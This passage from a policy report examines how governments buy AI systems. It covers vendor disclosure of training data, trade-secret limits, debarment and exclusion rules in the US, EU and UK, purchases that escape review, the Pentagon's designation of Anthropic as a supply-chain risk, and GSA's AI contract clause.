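Vendors were best at describing intended use and limitations, where 16 of the 39 forms earned the top score. On training data, 22 forms disclosed little or nothing, ten received the middle score and seven the top one. One vendor wrote that it had used "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", which could describe almost any model. In forms with the middle score, vendors usually named a type of data, such as public government web pages, but rarely explained how they had obtained it, which an agency would need to know to judge whether the collection was lawful.

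Performance claims were no easier to check. Twenty-one forms gave no test results, and 18 of them mentioned a measure of performance without a number. Another vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. None of the reported tests used a public dataset with which an agency could have repeated them.

These answers may understate what vendors would tell a customer in private. The forms are voluntary, and the coalition keeps them in a registry that works partly as a marketplace, so many vendors treated them as advertising. One official said that a vendor had made an honest attempt because it "felt safe in the relationship". Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation, followed by audits, pilots or other tests. A vague form shows only that an agency asked, and the standard in *Bridges* also requires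 the agency to satisfy itself about the answer.

### What an agency can correct from outside

If a vendor will not disclose how its model works, an agency can still adjust the model's results. *Fairness Theatre*, published in September 2026, tested how much this achieves. The researchers worked with a public college in Ontario whose early warning system predicts which new students are likely to drop out, so that advisers can contact them. The college had bought a platform that chose and built the model automatically. Staff could see little of how the platform prepared the data and could not change the algorithm it selected.

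The researchers could not experiment on the live system, so they built a replica using 168,550 of the college's student records. They then worked under the restrictions a vendor would impose, without inspecting, changing or retraining the model. They applied six published methods for making results fairer and measured the effects on 42,138 records set aside for testing.

Some methods changed almost nothing, and others moved the errors to different students. One method made the model about equally good at recognising successful men and women. But it also raised the share of struggling women wrongly marked as likely to succeed from 56% to 84%, and those women would get no call from an adviser. Another method equalised the groups by flagging about half of all students, or roughly 100 for each adviser at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students.

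Two methods widened a gap because they treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. They therefore favoured international students, whom the model already rated as more likely to succeed than domestic students. When the researchers set one of these methods to favour the group with the lower predictions instead, the gap shrank from 16.1 percentage points to 8.6, but the model then missed more of the domestic students who were struggling.

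The college could adjust scores and thresholds, but it could not change which facts the model used, what it was built to optimise or how it had been trained. If the training data were unlawful, adjusting the results would not correct that, because the model would still depend on the same data. The exact figures come from one college and a replica, so they may not match a live product, but the limits on the buyer are likely to be similar elsewhere.

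### How the layers of secrecy reinforce one another

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, but only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A vendor could lose that protection by giving an agency its training records without conditions, so it asks for a confidentiality clause. The clause can stop the agency from sharing the records with an outside expert or the public. EPIC and the Brennan Center for Justice warned in their *Comments Regarding the Office of Management and Budget’s Request for Information* (2024) that such clauses and contract limits on when agencies may fix errors in a vendor's system hinder oversight.

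Freedom of information laws let people request government records, but they usually exempt commercial secrets. Under the US federal law, an agency can withhold confidential commercial information. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the agency has not had to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The UK's law exempts trade secrets unless the public interest favours disclosure, and it separately exempts information given to the government in confidence.

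These exemptions should reassure vendors, but many still fear disclosure. The safest course for them is to give the agency nothing that a competitor could request, which leaves the agency with nothing to release to the public. Kuehnert and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent records requests to 42 US agencies and found that governments consistently lacked basic information, such as what data their systems had been trained on.

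Courts can also have trouble finding out how a vendor's system works. The vendor is often not a party to the case, so the person suing may need a separate order to obtain its records. In *Bridges* the judges had only an NEC employee's general description of the training data, and it was not their role to decide which expert was right.

Vendors have some good reasons for secrecy. A rival could copy a small company's prompts or methods, and one vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues, "that's our edge". Vendors also worry about legal risk. These reasons are weaker for the origin of training data. A carefully assembled dataset can be a valuable secret, but a vendor that trained its own model can usually say, without helping rivals much, whether it licensed or scraped the data. An agency that cannot get even this answer cannot tell whether the vendor is protecting an investment or hiding a breach.

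### Inspection without publication

A vendor can let outside experts examine its system without making the details public. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court granted a murder defendant's experts access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence, so that the defendant could test the evidence. A protective order barred the experts from sharing what they learned, which kept the code from the company's competitors.

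EPIC and the Brennan Center, two US advocacy groups, proposed similar purchasing arrangements. Vendors would deposit their source code and trained models with a third party for independent testing. Agencies would negotiate access to descriptions of training data for use only in audits, and the public would see versions that left out only genuine trade secrets. The groups were responding to federal guidance that the government has since replaced, but their proposals do not depend on it. Some model contracts now include disclosure terms.

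Confidential inspection has drawbacks. The agency needs an expert it can trust, and the public has to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence. A vendor that resells another company's model cannot deposit records it does not have. Inspectors also have to ask for data collection records and licences, because source code and a trained model may reveal errors without showing how the developer obtained the data.

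If a vendor refuses any inspection, the agency can do as the Houston judge described, and leave the secret intact but stop using the system for decisions that require an explanation. EPIC and the Brennan Center go further, advising agencies not to renew a contract if they cannot determine whether the system meets the rules on government AI.

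## What does procurement law check about a vendor, and which purchases avoid the check?

An agency needs a legal ground to reject the vendor with the best bid, even if it distrusts that vendor. Procurement law supplies such grounds and requires agencies to run some checks before awarding larger contracts. These checks cover the company's record, mainly its convictions, taxes, finances and performance on earlier contracts. The general rules in the United States, the EU and Britain do not require an agency to ask how a company obtained its training data. Agencies also acquire many AI tools without any of these checks.

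### When a breach can keep a vendor out

Before a US federal agency awards a contract, its contracting officer must find that the company is "responsible", meaning able and fit to do the work. The finding applies only to that contract. Debarment bars a company from new contracts with every federal agency for a fixed period, and suspension does so temporarily while an investigation or court case continues. EU and UK law list grounds for excluding a bidder, and the UK also has a central debarment list.

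| | US federal rules | EU Directive 2014/24 | UK Procurement Act 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a privacy or copyright breach bar a vendor? | Yes, if it seriously undermines the vendor's integrity | Yes, as "grave professional misconduct" | Yes, as professional misconduct that calls its integrity into question |
| Is exclusion mandatory for such a breach? | No | No, unless national law makes it so | No |
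| What proof is needed? | For debarment, a conviction, a civil judgment or a preponderance of the evidence; for suspension, "adequate evidence" | Any appropriate means, without a conviction | Evidence that satisfies the agency or minister, without a conviction |
| How can the vendor restore its standing? | Show that it is responsible now | Compensate, cooperate with investigators and prevent a repeat | Show that the conduct has stopped and is unlikely to recur |
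| How long does the breach count? | Debarment usually lasts up to three years | Up to three years from the relevant event | Generally five years |

In the United States, a company needs a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics to win a federal contract, and the contracting officer must reject any company that the available information does not clearly show to be responsible. But the officer makes this finding simply by signing the contract. The government's database of contractor misconduct mainly covers proceedings connected with federal contracts and grants, so a company fined for violating privacy by scraping the web for a commercial product would not normally have to report the fine there. The officer also cannot reject a small business as not responsible without referring the case to the Small Business Administration, which can overrule the officer.

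The specific causes for debarment include fraud, bribery, theft, tax evasion and antitrust offences, but not privacy or copyright violations. They also include "unfair trade practices", but the regulation defines that phrase as a few violations involving imports, export controls and false claims about foreign content, so it doesn't cover the kind of data collection that the FTC pursues. A debarring official who wanted to act on unlawful training data would usually need the catch-all cause, which covers any conduct serious enough to affect a company's present responsibility. Settlements make this harder because they can end a case without a final judgment, as Anthropic's copyright settlement did in the case over pirated books, and because officials count payment of such liabilities in a company's favour.

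Debarment also does little about a system that an agency already uses. The agency can generally let an existing contract run but normally cannot extend it or add work to it. British law goes further by giving agencies an implied right to end most public contracts if the supplier becomes excludable after the award. A British police force could therefore act on a regulator's finding during a contract.

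Several European regulators have fined Clearview, so it is a useful test of the EU rules. The directive's preamble gives violations of intellectual property rights as an example of grave professional misconduct. It doesn't mention data protection, but the Court of Justice has interpreted professional misconduct as wrongful conduct that affects a company's professional credibility. Repeated fines for scraping billions of photographs would probably qualify. The time limit is a bigger obstacle to excluding Clearview. In *Vossloh Laeis* (2018), a case about a cartel, the court held that the three-year limit runs from the competition authority's decision. If the same rule applied to data protection, an agency could no longer rely on the French, Italian and Greek fines of 2022, but it could use the Dutch fine of 2024 until sometime in 2027.

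The UK Act has governed most new public purchases outside Scotland since February 2025. Its mandatory grounds for exclusion cover offences such as fraud, bribery and modern slavery, but an agency must exclude a supplier on these grounds only if the circumstances are continuing or likely to recur. Ministers can also investigate a supplier and add it to the debarment list. In February 2025 they announced the first investigations, into companies that the Grenfell Tower fire inquiry had criticised. The government paused the investigations the next month to protect the criminal investigation into the fire, although the law did not require a conviction first.

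The rules on restoring a vendor's standing, which EU lawyers call self-cleaning, fit AI poorly because they focus on whether the company will behave better in future. A vendor could pay compensation, appoint a privacy officer and adopt a policy on scraping while still selling the model it trained unlawfully. A British agency might argue that the circumstances are "continuing" for as long as the vendor sells that model. This argument would be stronger if the model retained personal data, because the unlawful processing might then be continuing too. It would be weaker if the only breach was copying books several years earlier.

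### What the proposed EU Procurement Act would change

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a single Public Procurement Act to replace the 2014 directive and two related ones. Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation* explains that the Act would apply directly in every member state, leaving governments less room to add their own requirements.

The proposal does not appear to make privacy or copyright breaches a mandatory ground for excluding a bidder. An earlier draft from the European Commission kept mandatory exclusion for serious crimes such as corruption, human trafficking and terrorism, and added final criminal judgments for illegal deforestation. It moved breaches of EU laws on waste shipments, product design and pay transparency into an existing optional ground. Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026), which examined a leaked draft,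 explains that if a buyer set no selection criteria, any bidder not subject to mandatory exclusion could take part. If that rule remained, a buyer in a hurry would have even less reason to consider a vendor's record on data.

The reform would also let buyers run automated eligibility checks on companies through a digital marketplace, which the European Commission describes in *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. According to Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*, this should reduce the documents that bidders have to supply. Software can look up a conviction or an unpaid tax bill in a register, but it cannot easily decide whether a vendor's scraping amounted to grave professional misconduct. Agencies that rely on the automated result may therefore consider the optional grounds less often. The new system could help if it included regulators' privacy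 decisions, because a small town would then see a fine it might otherwise miss.

The proposal is stricter about security. From planning until the end of the contract, buyers would have to consider risks such as espionage, cyber-attacks and dependence on foreign suppliers, and could exclude bidders or terminate contracts because of them. A separate proposal to revise the EU's Cybersecurity Act would add grounds for excluding high-risk suppliers, according to a table of pending laws from the Austrian Ministry of Justice.

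Agencies will keep using the 2014 rules for several more years. The European Parliament's *Public Procurement Act* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the target for concluding negotiations, and the proposed regulation would not apply until two years after it entered into force.

### Rivals can challenge an award, but the public usually cannot

An agency that excludes a vendor risks being sued by it. In Austria, for example, the agency must notify the vendor in writing and give it time to respond, or the exclusion can be annulled, according to Global Law Experts. Accepting a vendor with a poor privacy record carries less risk for the agency, because the people whose data the vendor took did not bid for the contract.

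In the United States, only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest can file a bid protest, the usual way to challenge a federal award. Protests go to the Court of Federal Claims or the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO generally won't review a finding that the winner is responsible unless the winner failed a specific requirement in the solicitation or the contracting officer unreasonably ignored relevant information. EU law requires governments to offer a review to anyone who had an interest in obtaining the contract and suffered or risked harm from a breach of the rules, and it lets them extend that right to others. Under the UK Act, suppliers can sue an agency for breaching its duties if the breach has caused them loss or risks doing so.

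Competing suppliers have little reason to complain about the winner's training data. A rival may have scraped the same websites or built its product on the same company's model, so its complaint would invite questions about its own data. It also knows little about how the winner trained its system. A complaint about bid scoring is safer and usually easier to prove.

Rivals do sometimes object on privacy grounds when they can see the problem in the winning bid. In 2022, a company competing to supply software to German hospitals objected that the winner would host patient data with the Luxembourg subsidiary of a US group. A procurement tribunal agreed that the bid breached data protection law. The higher regional court in Karlsruhe reversed that decision. It held that the hospitals could rely on the winner's binding promise to process the data only in Germany unless they had concrete reasons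 to doubt it. The RCMP similarly argued in its defence that it could trust its vendor's assurances. Applied to training data, the court's reasoning would protect an agency that accepted a vendor's promise before any warning signs appeared.

Members of the public have a few weaker options. Anyone can write to a US debarring official about a company, but has no right to a decision. Federal taxpayers generally cannot sue over how the government spends money, although many states let residents challenge unlawful spending by a city. In England, campaign groups can apply for judicial review, but must first show a sufficient interest in the matter. In 2022 the High Court held that one such group, the Good Law Project, lacked standing to challenge contracts for Covid antibody tests.

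Competitors have the main right to challenge contracts, which is reasonable because they know the market and unlimited lawsuits could delay every purchase. But competitors may also have used unlawful training data, and outsiders cannot easily sue over it. Excluding a vendor then depends almost entirely on the agency, which wants the product, or on a central official with many other cases.

### Small purchases, trials and gifts

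Exclusion rules apply only to some purchases. The EU directive covers most supply and service contracts worth at least €140,000 for central government and €216,000 for local authorities. National rules govern smaller ones. US federal officials can generally spend up to $15,000 on a government card without seeking competing quotes. If a European city police force paid what Tuscaloosa pays for Clearview, the contract would be far below the EU threshold.

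Cities in the United States set their own spending limits, and staff can usually make purchases below them at their own discretion. "We subscribe to a mountain of stuff on our credit cards," one city's chief data officer said in interviews for *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025). An employee experienced in buying software said that the vast majority of the city's software purchases fell below the level that required a request for proposals. In another city, an IT director could find such purchases in the accounts afterwards but had no central control over them beforehand.

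A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that price thresholds are meant to "triage risk" by treating the most expensive projects as the riskiest. This works reasonably well for office furniture, where the main danger is wasting public money, but badly for AI. A $20 subscription can process as much sensitive information as an expensive system, and the legality of its training data doesn't depend on its price. One of the cities paid only $5 for a pilot of a generative AI tool.

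Free trials can avoid purchasing review altogether, as the RCMP's trial accounts with Clearview did. An employee accepts the vendor's standard terms online, so no procurement specialist or lawyer sees them. If the tool proves useful, the agency may buy it after its staff already depend on it.

Donated systems can avoid scrutiny even when they are large. New Orleans police used predictive software from the data company Palantir to decide where to send officers. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) explains that Palantir had donated the software to the city, so the arrangement did not go through the city council's usual debate and approval. Council members and other key officials did not know about it, and the public learned of it only in 2018.

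A city can close this route by changing its rules. One of the seven cities in the interview study centrally reviewed every arrangement with a company, including donations, because even a gift comes with a contract and a description of the work. Three cities had set up separate AI reviews, and several required one before staff used an AI tool, whatever it cost. In one city, the review was part of an online purchasing system the city already used for acquisitions, so staff were fairly confident they would catch AI products. Most of the other cities had no system this centralised.

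Even a compulsory IT review may not examine the vendor's conduct. In many cities, this review was the only check on AI, and it typically covered security, ease of use and compatibility with existing software. A privacy specialist in one city asked vendors how they had assembled their training data and whether people had consented, which she attributed to her office's focus on privacy. Officials in cities without privacy or surveillance policies were less likely to raise such questions and spoke more favourably about AI for policing.

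The interviews establish that routes that avoid a full competition are a normal part of city purchasing, and that employees often choose them because a competition can take months. They do not show what share of AI avoids review. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most guidance on responsible purchasing doesn't fit the majority of AI acquisitions, because it assumes a formal competition. That judgement is based on a small sample, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts and weighted towards large cities. Smaller cities may have even less capacity to review what their staff use.

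### AI that arrives through another contract

Cities that buy through a state's cooperative contract usually accept its terms unchanged. One city's chief information officer said staff were "very heavily incentivised" to use these contracts because the state got low prices and had already handled compliance. Relying on the state's review is sensible if the state looked into the vendor's data practices, but it may not have asked about AI if it was buying ordinary office software at the time.

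Resellers create a similar problem in federal purchasing. The contracting officer checks the company that signs the contract, which is generally responsible for checking its own subcontractors. A standard clause forbids contractors to give larger subcontracts to debarred companies, but it exempts commercial products sold off the shelf. A reseller might therefore supply an unmodified model from a developer that could not win the contract itself. In Britain, agencies running a competition must find out whether intended subcontractors are on the debarment list, but it is less clear whether this covers a developer that only licenses its model to the bidder.

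AI can also appear in software that an agency bought years earlier. Officials in several cities told Johnson and colleagues that vendors had switched on AI features in existing products, often without notifying the city, and that the staff in charge of AI found out only when a user mentioned it. One city had thousands of applications and platforms. The agency awards no new contract in these cases, so no rule prompts it to reconsider the vendor.

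The same thing happens in federal agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration (GSA), using 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviews with the officials involved. In one, GSA bought software for tracking building and equipment maintenance, and the vendor included a customer service chatbot that GSA had not listed as a requirement. GAO says vendor-driven purchases can bring agencies new technology faster, but warns that without AI terms in the contract, an agency may face unexpected costs or a system that becomes less reliable over time.

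The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) knew what it wanted but could not put it in the contract when it bought generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing damage from natural disasters. It used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long to meet its deadlines. The existing contract limited the AI terms FEMA could add, and officials told GAO that they could not require the vendor to test the system after the award. FEMA had stopped using the system by February 2026.

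FEMA's decision is easier to understand given how long the alternative can take. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a contract under the standard regulation can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer new. But quick purchases can include safeguards. Officials running Maven, a military programme that analyses aerial imagery, awarded small contracts to several vendors so that they could test the products before committing more money. Their early contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold vendors to account, and they added more specific ones later.

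The GAO sample was too small to represent all federal AI purchases, but it does show what experienced buyers worry about. Officials named six areas of difficulty, including testing, price, access to experts and rights over the government's own data. Whether a vendor had obtained its training data lawfully was not among them. The four agencies also weren't systematically recording what they had learned, so an official who discovered a problem with a vendor might not pass it on to the next buyer. GAO recommended that each agency require staff to collect these lessons, and all four agreed.

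Some federal purchases fall outside the standard regulation. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, using a power that Congress created for research and prototypes. These agreements can attract companies that avoid ordinary government contracts, but GAO has found that they risk reducing accountability and transparency. Rivals also have less chance to object, because when they protest, GAO generally reviews only whether the department was entitled to use that kind of agreement.

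Government-wide deals can make an AI product almost free. GSA started its OneGov programme in April 2025 to negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all federal agencies, and in August it announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* (Edwards, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic offered their tools to agencies for $1. It argues that agencies could become dependent on these companies and that a single security failure could expose data from across the government.

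A nominal price also gives an agency less reason to examine a purchase, because no manager has to defend a $1 item in a budget and no competitor can win the business by charging less. GSA could use a central deal to check a vendor once, far more thoroughly than a small agency could, but general procurement law does not require GSA to ask about training data. GSA reached its agreement with Anthropic about two months after the *Bartz* ruling on the company's pirated books, and no rule required GSA to treat that ruling as disqualifying.

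### The Pentagon excludes Anthropic

Six months after that agreement, another part of the US government moved to exclude Anthropic for a different reason. The company's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the court's opinion, reports what followed. On 24 February Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept such a term within three days, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical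 and within 180 days.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets agencies exclude technology suppliers that pose a security risk. It did not debar the company or find that it lacked integrity. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that the government more typically applies this label to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

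Anthropic challenged the decision, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work.

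A federal judge in California had ruled differently in August on a parallel designation under another law. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, arguing that the panel's decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

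The Pentagon acted five days after Anthropic's refusal, so a government can remove even a major AI vendor quickly if it has the legal power and wants to use it. But the 2018 law would rarely help an agency that discovered unlawful training data, because it concerns the risk that someone will sabotage or manipulate a product to spy on its users or disrupt their work. Pirated books or scraped photographs do not create that risk by themselves. An agency worried about them would have to use the slower rules on responsibility and debarment, or end the contract under the contract's terms.

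## What do government AI purchasing rules and contract clauses require of vendors?

General procurement law rarely requires an agency to ask how a vendor obtained its training data, but several governments now have purchasing rules specifically for AI. The newest is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which took effect on 19 October 2026. It gives US federal agencies strong rights over the data they put into a language model, but does not appear to address whether the developer built the model lawfully. The EU's model contract clauses do cover the developer's data, but they are optional.

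An agency that learns of a vendor's breach will check whether its contract required the vendor to disclose where its training data came from, and whether the vendor gave a warranty (a promise it is liable for if untrue) that it had obtained the data lawfully. The agency will also check whether it may audit the vendor and what it can do if the vendor breaks the terms.

Two memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), M-25-22 and M-26-04, set rules for how US agencies buy AI, and the GSA clause turns part of that policy into contract terms. The EU and Australia publish model clauses for agencies to adopt. Britain relies mostly on guidance, Canada on a directive that binds its own departments, and California on disclosure by vendors.

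| Rules | Must the vendor say where training data came from? | Must it warrant that it obtained the data lawfully? | May the agency audit? | What happens on breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, M-25-22 | No | No | Agencies must plan to monitor performance | Ordinary contract remedies |
| US, M-26-04 | Only as far as its published documentation does | No | Agencies can request test results and other documents | Termination, with the vendor paying to remove the system |
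| US, GSA clause | No known term | No known term | Agencies can test the system they use | Suspension or termination; the vendor's share of removal costs has a cap |
| EU high-risk model clauses | Yes | No separate warranty, but an indemnity for privacy and copyright claims | Yes | The indemnity, plus remedies in the main contract |
| UK guidance | No, though departments must publish records that cover data | No | If the contract allows it | Depends on the contract |
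| Canada's directive | The department must record who collected it | No; the duty falls on the department | Yes, including proprietary software | Internal measures against the department; the contract governs the vendor |
| Australian model clauses | If the agency adds a term | If the agency adds a term | If the agency adds a term | Depends on the contract |
| California | Yes, in a public summary, for generative AI | No | If the contract allows it | A bidder that hides generative AI can lose the contract |

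### The question that Washington dropped

M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (OMB, 2025), has governed most new federal AI purchases since autumn 2025. Agencies must specify in the contract who owns data and intellectual property, forbid the vendor to train commercial models on non-public agency data without explicit consent, and make sure they can take their data elsewhere. These requirements protect the agency as a customer but do not cover the data used to build a finished product. The memorandum also excludes AI embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, through which much AI reaches officials.

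An earlier OMB memorandum, M-24-10 of March 2024, came closer. It encouraged agencies buying face or fingerprint recognition systems to assess the risk that the training data had been collected unlawfully or without proper consent. Police forces that bought Clearview had failed to ask about this. Agencies could have ignored the encouragement, but it gave officials who wanted to ask a federal policy to cite. The Trump administration replaced the Biden-era rules in April 2025, and neither M-25-22 nor its companion on how agencies use AI, M-25-21, includes the passage.

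M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), implements a July 2025 executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI". It requires agencies to obtain basic documents about any large language model they buy, including an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. A card is a short technical summary published by the developer, and it often describes training data in a sentence or two. Agencies can ask for more, such as what the developer did during training that affects accuracy. But these disclosures are meant to detect political slant, so a vendor could comply with a model trained on pirated books if the model's answers were accurate and neutral.

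### Inside the GSA clause

Clause 552.239-7001 goes into contracts that GSA runs for agencies across the government. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it applies only when the government is buying a large language model, or a chatbot, agent, document tool or similar product in which such a model is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It does not apply if only the contractor uses the model, internally, or if the government does not need or use the model's functions in the product. The clause would therefore not cover a face-search tool that does not use a language model, or a statistical tool that scores benefit claims.

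Suppose a federal benefits office buys a tool that summarises claimants' letters. The letters and summaries are government data. The first draft of GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government full ownership of such data and of any custom version of the model, while vendors kept their underlying models. Vendors could use the data and custom versions only to perform and support the contract. They could not, for example, use the letters for marketing or to improve models for other customers. Later versions of the clause kept this basic division.

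The final text also protects what GSA calls "government usage context", meaning records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or let someone infer its non-public activities. A log showing that the benefits office had begun asking about one type of fraud could qualify even if it named no claimant. When the contract ends, the contractor must delete government data and custom work, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", and document the deletion, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026).

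The flow-down determines which other companies must accept these terms. The reseller must pass the clause to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model, but the final text counts a company as a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or otherwise handles government data in connection with the contract. The integrator is covered because it reads the letters. The developer is also covered if it hosts the model and receives each letter over the internet, but not if the integrator downloaded the model and runs it on its own servers, because the developer then never receives the letters.

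The contractor must use "best efforts" to carry out due diligence when selecting and overseeing subcontractors. American courts disagree about how much effort that phrase requires, but it does not require the contractor to guarantee a result. Contractors show compliance through the flow-down terms, written statements from subcontractors and records of their own checks. The prime contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause. In the benefits example, the reseller would have to ask the integrator how it stores and separates the letters. The duty, as GSA and Wiley describe it, would not require the reseller to ask what data the developer trained on.

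A contractor must also tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. For example, the reseller would have to report that the integrator had used claimants' letters to train a product for private insurers. Training the model on stolen medical records would not violate the clause, so if a court found that the developer had done this, the reseller would not have to report it, and the benefits office might learn of it from the news.

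The government's audit right is a right to run automated tests on the system as agency staff actually use it, and contractors must make best efforts to provide the tools. Contractors must also give notice within seven days of identifying a change that materially worsens bias, safety limits, performance or truthfulness. Before retiring a model, they must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to its replacement for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. Zava observes that this gives little protection when another company controls the model, since the contractor then only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and try to get access to the successor. An agency whose model disappeared after a regulator ordered its deletion would probably be in that position.

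### From the March draft to the final text

GSA published the first draft of its AI clause on 6 March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* treats that dispute as the background to the draft, and two of the draft's terms support that reading. One would have given the government a licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the other would have barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's own policies. After industry objected, GSA published a revised draft in June and the final text at the end of September.

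| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Any AI capability | Language models that process government data, unless incidental or embedded in a common commercial product | Products in which a language model is a material feature, expressly including document and productivity tools |
| Other companies | Contractor answers for every company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Terms for subcontractors that handle government data |
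| Foreign AI | Banned, down to components | Contractors must maximise use of US-controlled models | Contractors need not pass foreign-control terms down to fully open models or open-source components |
| Political neutrality | Contractor must follow "unbiased AI principles" | Same, without the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion | Mostly gone; contractor must make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
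| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Cost of removing a system | Vendor pays reasonable costs if it breached the neutrality principles | Same, with a cap, and only after notice and a chance to fix the problem | At most 25% of the affected order, after termination for cause |

The June draft also narrowed the government's licence to the purposes of each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft added a sentence exempting contractors from disclosing source code, model weights or trade secrets.

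Most of these changes narrowed the contractor's duties, but they broadened the agency's right to suspend use. Will (2026) notes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the June wording tied suspension to unresolved performance issues and the final wording does not. An agency could therefore suspend a model because of troubling information about its training data, even though the clause sets no standard for that data.

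GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, which is binding until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. Contracting officers can also add the clause to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, on 6 November. Vendors on the schedule normally receive such changes as a mass modification. In its advice on the March draft, the law firm Bradley (2026) told contractors to raise objections during the 60 days before accepting one, because a company that accepts without analysis has probably given up its chance to negotiate.

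### Whose data does it protect?

The clause's name changed in June from safeguarding "Artificial Intelligence Systems" to safeguarding "Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes the resulting duties as those of contractors that process government data. These duties do not cover the people whose books, posts or photographs trained the model.

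The March draft, the broadest of the three, contains no term on where the original training data came from or whether the developer obtained it lawfully. Its definition of government data covers what the agency submits and what the system returns, and its ban on training protects that data from future use. Its privacy paragraph concerns personal information that officials type in. None of the reported changes in June or September appears to have added a duty concerning the developer's own data.

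An agency could try to use the March draft's documentation paragraph to ask about training data. The paragraph required the contractor to supply, on request, existing commercial documents that showed compliance, including any information the government needed to evaluate the system's risks. An official might argue that unlawful training data is a risk because a court could order changes to the product. But the vendor would only have to supply existing documents, and the June exemption for trade secrets would have given it another reason not to disclose its sources.

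The final text mentions training in two other places. One requires the contractor to make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model so that it answers factual questions accurately, which concerns the quality of the result. The other is the definition of a "fully open model", which requires the developer to make its training, validation and testing datasets available for public inspection, along with its code and the model itself. An agency buying such a model could inspect the data, and the exemption from foreign-control terms gives contractors a small reason to offer one. This disclosure will not expose the worst cases, because a developer that had trained on pirated books could hardly publish them without infringing copyright again.

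General contract terms do not cover what a developer did before the contract. Federal commercial contracts have long required contractors to obey the laws that apply to their performance of the contract, but a developer that scraped photographs in 2022 was not performing a contract signed in 2026. The standard copyright indemnity has much the same limit.

### What industry objected to

Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have been responsible for its AI supplier's compliance with every term, even though it had obtained the supplier's service under a standard click-through agreement it could not negotiate. The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms between the government and the contractor, but it cannot bind a developer that never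 agreed to it.

The June draft tried to solve this by giving each company in the chain its own terms. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these terms would reach developers and operators with no part in the main contract. The PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and asked GSA to phase in the clause.

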